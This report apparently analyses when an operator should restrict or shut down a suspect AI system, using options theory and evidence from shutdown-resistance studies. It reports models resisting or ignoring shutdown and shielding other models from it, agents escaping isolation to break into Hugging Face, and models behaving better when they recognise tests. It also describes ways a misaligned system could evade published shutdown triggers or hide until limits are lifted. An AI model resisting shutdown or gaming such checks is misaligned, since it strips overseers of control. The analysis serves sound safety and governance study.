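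Closing a firm involves both kinds of ambiguity. Suppose a firm costs 100 a year to run and its revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, independently each year. Money next year counts for 90 per cent of money now. Closing the firm brings in somewhere between 0 and 400, with an average of 200. Miao and Wang's formula then gives the revenue below which the owner should close, depending on how much weight she puts on the worst case instead of her own estimate:

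| Weight on the worst case for future revenue | No weight on the worst closing value | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 75 | 48 |
| Half | 111 | 98 | 85 |
| Full | 120 | 110 | 100 |

The owner closes sooner when she has less trust in future revenue, but waits longer if it is the closing value she trusts less. In the bottom row, she puts no value on waiting. Miao and Wang suggest, without testing the idea, that ambiguity might explain why many IT firms closed quickly when, under the standard theory, they would have stayed open despite their losses.

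Ambiguity about the danger is therefore a reason for an AI operator to shut a system down sooner than the earlier thresholds imply, while ambiguity about what a shutdown would destroy is a reason to wait. An operator who is unsure mainly about the danger should also be slower to reopen a restricted system than those thresholds imply, because reopening, like building the factory, comes before the ambiguous results.

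The calculation can also be useful when the operator knows little about the chance of misalignment. In the worked example with a loss of 1,000 and a perfect signal, restriction was best for any chance between about 3 and 85 per cent, so an operator who can say only that the chance is between 5 and 50 per cent doesn't need a better estimate. But if her range extends to 90 per cent, she must shut down under the worst-case rule, so whoever sets the top of the range makes the decision. Nishimura and Ozaki assume that the plausible probabilities all lie close to a reference estimate, but nobody has such an estimate for a suspect AI system.

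### If the loss has no limit

Miao and Wang also assume that every gain and loss is bounded. The worked example shows how much depends on this assumption. With a perfect signal, restriction is the best of the three choices (full operation for a period, restriction for a period, or a final shutdown) only within these limits:

| Loss if control is lost | Chance of misalignment at which restriction is best |
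|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3% to 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.33% to 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.033% to 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033% to 0.47% |

Both limits fall towards zero as the loss grows. If the loss is unbounded, any chance of misalignment, however small, requires a shutdown, and a test that left a one-in-a-billion chance of it could never justify a restart. By the same reasoning, AI systems that had never aroused suspicion would also have to be shut down, since nobody can rule out misalignment completely.

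The method fails altogether if a shutdown could also lead to catastrophe, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Every choice then has an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives the same result for a hazard of 20 per cent as for one of 2 per cent.

One reply is to stop weighing catastrophe against money and choose whichever action gives the lowest total chance of catastrophe, much as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does for pauses in AI development. This rule can rank the choices again. But it favours a shutdown whenever that reduces the danger, however slightly and at whatever cost.

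Another reply is that few operators act as if the loss were unlimited. Suppose an operator released the system permanently when she thought it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misaligned. Given the earnings in the example, the release made sense only if she valued the loss at less than about 100,000. At that figure, she should prefer a final shutdown to restriction once the chance of misalignment exceeds 4.5 per cent. This only tests whether her decisions are consistent with each other, and her original release may have been reckless.

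### When the system can respond

Standard options models treat the hazard as a matter of chance, like the price of gold, which doesn't change because a mine's owner is thinking of closing. But a capable AI system that pursues its own aims might work out what would lead to a shutdown and adjust its behaviour. The signal about the hazard would then depend on what the option's holder does, which violates a condition that Adner and Levinthal take from financial options.

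Good behaviour under review would be weaker evidence of alignment if some misaligned systems recognised the review and behaved well during it. If about two thirds of them did so, a test that would otherwise catch half of misaligned systems would catch only about 17 per cent. In the worked example, the signal became useless below that level. Bad behaviour would remain strong evidence of misalignment, because a system that was hiding its aims would have avoided it.

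The hazard would also depend on the operator's plans. A system that expects a review to expose it has a reason to escape beforehand, while one that expects to pass has a reason to wait until the operator lifts the limits. In the example, restriction and a temporary shutdown were worth about the same when the hazard under restriction was 2 per cent and the loss from losing control was 10,000. Any rise in the hazard before the review would then make the temporary shutdown the better choice.

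Published triggers have a similar weakness. If the operator announces that five unexplained connections in a day will trigger a shutdown, a system that learns of the rule can make four a day indefinitely. A hostile agent that knew of OpenAI's 30-minute limit for checking alerts would know how long it might have. If the operator secretly draws the threshold at random from one to five, four connections will trigger a shutdown four times out of five, but the lower thresholds will also stop more harmless systems.

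An operator can keep the criteria secret and still fix them in advance, as Adner and Levinthal advise, by giving them to an outside reviewer who can check that she applies them. The public and the customers would then have to trust the reviewer.

A responsive system also undermines the assumption that flexibility never hurts. Someone deciding alone can ignore an option she doesn't want. But if an operator is known to renew restrictions after a quiet month, a misaligned system has a reason to stay quiet. The operator removes that reason by committing to shut the system down on a set date unless investigators have found a harmless cause, but this may provoke an earlier escape attempt. Adner and Levinthal note that economists have combined options with game theory to study rival companies, but the results depend heavily on figures that nobody can estimate accurately.

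This objection is weakest when the cause is a software bug, since a bug doesn't anticipate a review. But an operator who cannot rule out an adversary has a better reason than a mine owner to use the worst-case rule, because a misaligned system, unlike the gold market, might work against the operator and choose the moment when escape is most likely to succeed.

### What remains useful

McGrath and colleagues find four meanings of "real option" in the literature, the loosest of which is a heuristic for making commitments in stages. For a suspect AI system, the method is easier to defend as a heuristic than as a valuation, because the figure of 83 for restriction depends on a probability nobody has measured, a loss that may have no agreed limit, and a hazard that may respond to the operator's plans.

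The break-even points are still useful because people may be able to judge whether a figure is above or below a threshold without knowing it exactly. An operator may not know how likely misalignment is, for example, but still be confident that the probability is above 3 per cent. If she and her critics disagree about restriction only because one side puts the loss at 1,000 and the other at 100,000, another month of testing may not settle the argument.

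Adner and Levinthal also suggest that, where the criteria for stopping are not obvious, decision-makers plan the sequence of experiments that would test the most promising paths. For an operator, this means deciding which explanation of the suspicious behaviour to test first and who may change those criteria, and checking whether a system that was trying to pass each test would produce the same result.

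## Does the power to shut down survive a period of restriction?

In the worked example, restriction beats a temporary shutdown only if the operator can still stop the system when the evidence arrives. She can lose that power if the system resists or escapes, if nobody has the authority or the organisation to stop it in time, or if so many people rely on it that stopping it would do more harm than good. Researchers have tested for resistance in tens of thousands of laboratory trials, and a legal scholar has counted how often authority was missing in past incidents. The concern about dependence still rests mostly on argument.

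### Do models stop when told to?

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of AI agents doing software work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and noted what the model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, or 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

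Most models stopped nearly every time. The overall failure rate was 0.8 per cent on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers at work. Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read during its task, as an attacker might. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

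| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

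Models that readily obey their operator also tend to obey an impostor if they have no way to check who is asking. In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models for this trade-off by telling them either to wait and give up a higher payoff or to act and accept a lower one. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions, and two resisted both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when told to without also being easy to exploit. For a suspect system, stopping wrongly is usually less harmful than continuing wrongly, since it only loses some running time, but a signature check reduces the need to choose between the two.

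An alarm that sounds only when a model refuses would miss most failures on both benchmarks, because most of the models that didn't stop carried on issuing commands, and fewer than a third formally refused or asked for a delay. In the recordings of real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models often gave finishing the task as their reason, and Kimi K3 took a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry.

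Schlatter and colleagues found much higher rates in an experiment that the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

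Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Explaining why they had to shut down also worked, even though the reason given was that a more capable system would replace them. Much of the resistance in this experiment may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

Models may also protect each other from shutdown. Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* reports on an April 2026 study in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models tasks that would shut down another AI system. The researchers found that models defied instructions so that the other system would not be shut down. An operator who relies on one AI system to switch off another should therefore test whether it will do so.

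### From laboratory rates to a hazard

An operator cannot use any of these percentages as the hazard in the worked example. ShutdownMod measures whether a model agrees to stop, but an operator who controls the machines can cut the power without its agreement. The tests also blocked the models' commands, so a model that carried on had no chance to interfere with the shutdown.

Agreement matters more when many copies are running. If an operator asked 1,200 copies to stop, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would leave about four running, and a rate of 11.7 per cent would leave about 140. The operator would need a way to stop the remaining copies without their cooperation.

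A low rate of resistance to shutdown can also hide the behaviour that would matter most during a long restriction. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown. Their tests also cover only goals given to the models in the task. A misaligned system might have acquired other goals in training, and might resist harder to protect them.

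Models may behave better if they recognise a test. AI judges estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged about 95 per cent or higher for the two benchmarks, 79 per cent for the recordings of real developers and 81 per cent for genuine transcripts. Because the recordings scored close to genuine transcripts, their 1.4 per cent failure rate is probably the best guide to ordinary use, although it still comes from software work and is weak evidence about a system that is trying to escape.

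Evidence from deployed systems is scarce. *The Law of Stop* analyses 1,213 incidents, and only two involve a system resisting interruption. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither incident clearly shows that the system anticipated a shutdown and tried to prevent it.

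The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident is better evidence that isolation can fail than that the agents would have resisted being switched off. OpenAI may well have been able to switch them off, but for those four days it didn't know they were the source.

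### Thorstad's case against assuming that shutdown is difficult

Thorstad accepts that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations. But he argues that nobody has shown that it is hard to build capable agents that would accept shutdown when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In his view, the arguments that it is hard depend on assumptions their supporters have not defended.

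One argument is that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will try to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would get in the way of many of them. The argument therefore also depends on which goals an agent will have and how much weight it will give each one.

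Elliott Thornley has proved a more formal result, using a model in which an agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it. If six conditions hold and the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent people from pressing it. One of the conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards.

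Thorstad adds an earlier step in which people ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so it may change what the agent expects to happen. An agent that respects human preferences would also distinguish between tampering with the button before it was asked to stop and doing so afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he tells it to.

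Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, any set of rewards that favours shutdown can then be turned into an equally likely set that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown. Thorstad objects that this assumption leaves no room for learning from similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one either.

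These objections are good reasons not to assign a high hazard to every AI system on theoretical grounds. They are less reassuring about a suspect system, because Thorstad's reply to Thornley relies on the agent caring what people want, which the operator has begun to doubt. Thorstad also does not discuss whether an agent will preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes over time. An operator planning a long restriction needs to know this, and will have to judge it from the system's record, including whatever made it suspect.

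### Who has the authority?

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez asks what stopped AI systems that had caused harm, and what could have stopped the others. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He developed his questions on 80 incidents, then had two AI models from rival companies independently code the other 1,400. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

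Perez counts a stop as available if somebody could have used it, whether by pressing a switch or by invoking a legal power. No stop occurred in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent of the total. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if somebody had had the legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the necessary technology (126 cases). Missing authority accounts for 80 per cent of the 632 cases, but about 42 per cent of all the incidents.

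The results differ for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision and are the closest match to most of the suspect systems discussed here. The technology to stop the system was missing in 30 agentic cases, and the authority to stop it was missing in only 5. Perez's counts also imply that 82 agentic incidents involved no stop, and that in 47 of those a stop was available but not used. The share of unused stops was much lower for non-agentic systems, at about 26 per cent.

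These figures are rough. The two AI models agreed only 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements about agentic systems himself, but when he rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, he changed 5. He also classed harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. Two thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles or robots, and a crash that is over in seconds is poor evidence of whether a system can still be shut down after months of restriction. The database doesn't record whether authority grew or shrank while a system was under suspicion.

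Perez's survey of 40 laws, standards and company policies shows that there is little shutdown authority to lose during a period of restriction. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and several of the enacted laws in the survey are not yet in force. Only three target a system in operation, rather than a service or the system's place on the market: the EU AI Act, an older South Korean law on digital services, and Vietnam's AI law. No leading AI developer's safety framework provides for halting a model already running.

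A restriction can even weaken the legal case for a shutdown. South Korean agencies can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb, and Vietnam's power to suspend a system generally depends on a serious incident. If a restriction prevents such incidents, the authorities may have no grounds to go further even though the underlying danger remains. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must suspend its use if they have reason to consider it a risk. But no public authority can operate the stop button that the Act requires.

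The United States government had to improvise in June 2026, when it used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish relaunching them until 1 July. A government that wants to choose between a narrow and a wider restriction therefore has to make sure in advance that the developer can carry out both.

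### Who controls the switches?

Someone with clear authority to order a shutdown may still not control the equipment. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes possible interventions at different levels, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has its own "intervention owners", who have technical control and may not work for the developer.

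An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, it could block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, it could disconnect one chip or the whole building. How broad it should be depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, several owners may have to coordinate broader measures, which would disrupt more uninvolved people.

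This gives the operator a reason to limit where a suspect system runs, because each extra host that has to act makes a shutdown less reliable. Suppose copies run on machines belonging to five companies, all five have to act to shut the system down, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of acting in time. The chance that at least one fails is about 23 per cent. In the worked example, a temporary shutdown is better than restriction when this chance is above 19 per cent. But if any one of the five could stop every copy, the chance that all five fail would be about three in ten million. Adding switches that each work alone therefore makes a shutdown more reliable, provided that they don't share a weakness.

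Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where an incident comes from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them and how to check that it worked. An operator can answer most of these questions at the start of a restriction, but has to keep the answers current because staff leave, contracts change and copies of the system move to new machines.

### When stopping costs too much

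People may come to depend on an AI system so much that shutting it down is no longer sensible, even though it is still technically possible. David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

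The worked example shows how this could end an operator's power to stop a suspect system. Suppose the evidence at her review date leaves a 30 per cent chance of misalignment. A final shutdown would avoid an expected loss of 300 and give up 63 in expected earnings, so it is worth 237 more than returning the system to full operation. But if an abrupt stop would cause more than 237 in damage to hospitals and companies that rely on the system, she would do better to keep it running. If that damage starts at 50 and doubles every six months, it passes 237 after about 13 and a half months.

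Her decision at that point would be reasonable, since the damage to her customers would be real. But she would have been wrong to let them become so dependent while she was still investigating. A restriction can make this problem worse if it keeps the service open only for the most essential users, because a later shutdown would hurt them most. In the invented incident, for example, the company exempted safety-critical customers from its cap.

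Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI systems take over that work, people could gradually lose influence without any system seizing power.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe such a path in three stages: people transfer important decisions to AI systems, their own ability to decide declines, and eventually they have no realistic way to recover it. They stress that delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how likely the path is or how quickly anyone would follow it. For a single suspect system,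 the practical question is whether customers could switch to something else and how long that would take.

### Danger per month and danger per step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state hazard, like the one in the worked example, comes from being in a situation, so it grows with the time spent there. A step hazard comes from making a change, such as installing a more capable version of a model or giving the model a new permission, and doesn't depend on how long the operator waits beforehand.

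Suppose a suspect system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping in each month that it runs, and each upgrade adds a one-off chance of 5 per cent. With four upgrades in a year, the chance of escape over that year is about 28 per cent. If the operator freezes all upgrades, it falls to about 11 per cent. But the frozen system is still running, and after about 32 months its cumulative chance of escape also reaches 28 per cent.

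Freezing upgrades therefore helps in the short run, but it leaves the state hazard in place. If the operator intends to make the same upgrades later, she has only postponed the step hazards, and she faces the state hazard every month she waits. A full shutdown removes nearly all of the state hazard, except the risk that somebody steals the stored weights and runs them elsewhere.

### Which restrictions help?

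Most restrictions slow one way of losing the power to shut down a system but do little about the others. No experiment has compared how well different restrictions preserve that power, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence and arguments above.

| Restriction | Resistance or escape | Missing authority or coordination | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing permissions and outside connections | Slows it, if the operator knows them all | Slows it, because fewer outsiders have to act | Little effect |
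| Limiting the number of copies and hosts | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it slightly |
| Freezing upgrades | Avoids step hazards only | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limiting prompts per customer | Little effect, unless users cause the danger | Little effect | Slows it slightly |
| Refusing new customers and requiring a backup | Little effect | Little effect | Slows it considerably |

An operator who is worried mainly about escape should first restrict the system's permissions and the hosts it can run on. If escape seems unlikely but customers are quickly building on the system, the operator should first require them to keep a backup. A cap on prompts is often the easiest restriction to impose, but it does little to preserve the option of shutting the system down later.

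Short, scheduled stoppages could help with all three problems. If the operator switches the system off for an hour each week, she loses about 0.6 per cent of its running time. She learns whether the switch works, whether every host responds and whether anyone disputes her authority. Customers also have a reason to keep their backups working. But a misaligned system might cooperate with a stoppage it expects to be brief, so a successful stoppage is better evidence about the people involved than about the system.

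## Does a restricted system reveal what the decision needs?

Restricting a suspect AI system until a review date has option value only if the operator can still switch it off then and might learn something in the meantime that changes her decision. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how such evidence arrives.

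### Evidence that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will one day cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely. If μ is the current probability of a flaw, and λ is the yearly rate at which a flawed technology would cause the disaster, μ changes at the rate

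−λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, the probability of a flaw starts at 20 per cent, and a flawed technology takes 20 years on average to cause the disaster. The probability of a flaw falls to about 13 per cent after ten years without a disaster and to about 8 per cent after 20.

In this model, people learn equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The only loss from waiting is therefore the forgone output. The sectors with the least potential for damage should switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the example, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

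This model implies that neither restricting a suspect AI system nor shutting it down loses any information, so the choice between them depends only on earnings, danger and the cost of restarting. The model also supports restricting some uses. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the rest free to use it.

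The model's assumption about learning fits a suspect system poorly. An idle system doesn't produce evidence unless somebody studies it. In the model, the bad news is the disaster itself, and the news is useful because many sectors can still avoid or abandon the technology. If the disaster is a loss of control, the news comes too late for the operator to use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse, but leave such experiments to future work.

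### Evidence that comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible use that society allows. At 40 per cent of full use, for example, that chance is 40 per cent.

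Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 5. The chance that it is harmful is 30 per cent, and the second period counts for 90 per cent of the first. Society can stop using it at any time. These are the values of three choices for the first period:

| Use in the first period | Result now | Later result, in today's terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
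| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Full | −0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

Partial use is the worst choice because society bears the expected damage and then stops anyway. Even if use at 40 per cent reveals no harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls only to about 20.5 per cent, but continuing is worthwhile only below 20 per cent. The same thing happened in the earlier example when a test caught fewer than 17 per cent of dangerous systems.

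Gans concludes that when adoption is reversible, learning from use generally favours adopting faster. In this example, full use is best up to a 32 per cent chance of harm, and no use is best above that.

Partial use can be best if adoption is permanent. With a 22 per cent chance of harm and the other figures unchanged, the best choice is about 44 per cent of full use, which is worth 0.06, while full use is worth −0.19. These figures are calculated directly from the model's assumptions because the 2024 draft has algebra errors in its solutions. Gans's model can therefore support a partial restriction when wider use would be hard to undo, but it does not include the possibility that a system escapes.

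Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that evidence comes from use, but in their model the first users reveal the most. If κ users are enough to guarantee useful information, a test with a smaller number n succeeds with probability

(n/κ)ᵃ, where a is less than 1.

Suppose κ is a million and the test has 10,000 users. If the exponent a is 0.5, the chance of learning something is 10 per cent, and if a is 0.2, it is about 40 per cent. In Gans's model, which corresponds to an exponent of 1, the chance is 1 per cent. The case for restricting a system's users depends heavily on a, and neither paper estimates it.

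Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage approach when the danger is uncertain enough. A regulator first limits the system to a test group, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The best group size depends on the value of the information and the expected harm from each extra user. Developers would choose too large a group, because they bear less of the harm and tend to be more optimistic. If a release is irreversible, the test has no value in the model, and the regulator should either allow or forbid the release from the start.

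The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of this kind of testing. Its policy conclusion has changed since the 2023 version, in which Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that testing combined with developer liability came close to the best outcome.

The models have these implications for a suspect system:

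| Where evidence comes from | Partial restriction | Full shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone (Acemoglu and Lensman) | Loses no information | Loses no information |
| Use, in proportion to its scale (Gans) | May reveal too little to change the decision | Ends learning |
| Use, mostly by the first users (Guerreiro and colleagues) | Keeps much of the learning at a fraction of the harm | Ends learning |

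A real system can produce evidence in more than one of these ways, and Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both time and use in their speed limit.

Apart from Acemoglu and Lensman's, these models treat use as a single quantity, but an operator also has to choose which uses to allow. Ten thousand recipe requests may provide no evidence of what a system would do with access to outside servers. If she removes that access completely, she also loses the chance to see how the system uses it. The recording gateway described earlier would partly preserve that evidence. She should therefore judge a restriction by whether the suspicious behaviour could still appear in a harmless form.

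### When has enough evidence arrived?

Statisticians have studied how long to watch a stream of evidence before raising an alarm. Albert Shiryaev solved a standard version in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963). A process starts out normal and may become faulty at an unknown moment. An observer sees one noisy measurement after another and wants to stop soon after the fault appears, without stopping a process that is still normal. She minimises

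P(false alarm) + c × (expected delay after the fault),

where c is the cost of one period's delay relative to the cost of a false alarm.

After each measurement x, she updates the probability p that the fault has already appeared. If a normal process becomes faulty with probability r in each period, her estimate just before the new measurement is q = p + (1 − p)r. Afterwards it is

p′ = q f₁(x) / [q f₁(x) + (1 − q) f₀(x)],

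where f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the probabilities of that measurement from a faulty and a normal process. Shiryaev proved that she should stop the first time this probability reaches a fixed level. The level is lower when delay is more expensive and higher when false alarms are.

For a suspect AI system, the fault could be a dangerous change introduced by an update. If the system has been either dangerous or safe from the start, r is zero. The operator still revises her estimate in the same way, but her suspicion may also fall low enough for her to lift the restriction.

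Two of Shiryaev's assumptions are risky when applied to a suspect AI system. He assumes that the observer can still raise the alarm however long she waits, but the system might escape before the probability reaches the stopping level. He also assumes that her decision to keep watching doesn't affect the measurements, and a suspect system might behave differently while somebody is watching.

### What a quiet month proves

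Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. A safe system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a suspicious incident in any month, for example through a software bug. A dangerous one has a 40 per cent chance, unless it behaves well while restricted, in which case its chance is also 5 per cent.

If every dangerous system shows itself in this way, a quiet month has a probability of 60 per cent for a dangerous system and 95 per cent for a safe one. The updated chance of danger after one quiet month is

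(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 6.6 per cent.

The next columns show what happens if some dangerous systems behave well for as long as the restriction lasts:

| Quiet months | No dangerous systems hide | Half hide | Nine in ten hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 0.04% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

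In the last column, further quiet months barely lower the chance of misalignment. They rule out the dangerous systems that would have shown signs of misalignment by then, but the ones that hide it look the same as safe systems however long the operator waits. With the stakes in the earlier example, returning a system to full operation was worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment was below 8.3 per cent, a level the operator would never reach by waiting.

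An incident is also weaker evidence if most dangerous systems hide. An incident in the first month would raise her estimate from 10 to 47 per cent if none of them hid, but only to about 16 per cent if nine in ten did. Her estimate therefore moves slowly in both directions, and she may keep renewing the restriction because she never has a strong reason to end it.

Updates can make a safe system dangerous. If each month's update has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, a quiet month in the last column raises her suspicion from about 9.1 to 10 per cent, which is another reason to freeze updates during a restriction.

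### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Researchers trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information. The training made these actions much rarer in a wide range of tests but did not eliminate them.

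The trained models also wrote more often, in their reasoning before acting, that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it described the situation as a test and more if it described the situation as real. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

Developers have since reported similar difficulties in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that during Apollo's preliminary work, the model mentioned that it was being tested. This happened so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more research.

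Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only if the model writes down what affects its behaviour. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described internal signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. An operator can therefore treat a written plan to evade a limit as a serious warning, but should put less weight on the absence of one.

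None of this shows how many dangerous systems would hide during a real restriction. A model may recognise an artificial test more easily than an ordinary customer's request passing through a monitored gateway. But the restriction itself can provide clues, such as missing tools and blocked connections. The evidence is strong enough to reject the first column of the table as a safe assumption, but not to determine which of the other columns the operator should use.

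### Silence near a decision

Regulators and customers face a further problem because much of what they know about a system comes from its developer. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that decides both when to change its product and how often to publish evidence about performance and safety. The company can make a cheap, reversible patch or what Buhai calls a pivot, a change that costs more and is harder to reverse.

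The company privately observes the condition of its technology, while outsiders see only noisy reports at the times it allows. It patches when the condition falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it reaches an upper one. The company stops publishing for a short time when the condition is close to either trigger. Outsiders' beliefs then follow a predictable path until publication resumes, because no new reports arrive to move them suddenly. Buhai shows that these silences lead the company to act exactly at its triggers instead of choosing at random between acting and waiting.

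Outsiders therefore receive the least new evidence just when the company is closest to a decision. They still know when the company has gone silent, because in the model it announces its rule in advance and everyone can see when publication is off. A regulator could even take the silence as a warning that a decision is near, though an unannounced silence would be harder to interpret.

Buhai argues that short silences increase the combined benefit to the company and its buyers, and suggests that regulators allow them but limit their length and frequency. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, a serious omission if the product is a suspect AI system. The model is also about product releases, so its result doesn't show that a company would go silent before a shutdown.

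The theory predicts that the number and variety of a company's technical reports will fall before a major release and jump when it happens. Flat or rising publication beforehand would count against the theory. A regulator can set a reporting schedule before that test is done. A developer that must hand over incident logs every week during a restriction has less freedom to withhold evidence as the review date approaches.

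### Learning without keeping the system in service

Some evidence already exists when suspicion arises. Logs record what the system did before anyone restricted it, so a later change in its behaviour cannot alter them. Investigators can check which instructions came before an unexplained connection and whether the same pattern occurred elsewhere. They should first preserve these logs, including records of ordinary behaviour for comparison. Logs still have gaps, and they cannot show how the system would have responded to a situation it never met.

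Offline tests can fill some of those gaps. Gans calls this "lab learning" and warns that it may reveal direct effects but miss how people change their behaviour around AI. That limitation matters less for a suspected connection to an outside server than for the system's suspected influence on millions of users.

Investigators can replay real tasks from the logs, change one detail at a time and see whether the suspicious behaviour returns. Real tasks are also harder for the model to recognise as tests than invented ones. But the model is still running, so the laboratory needs to be secure. Isolation can fail, as it did with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

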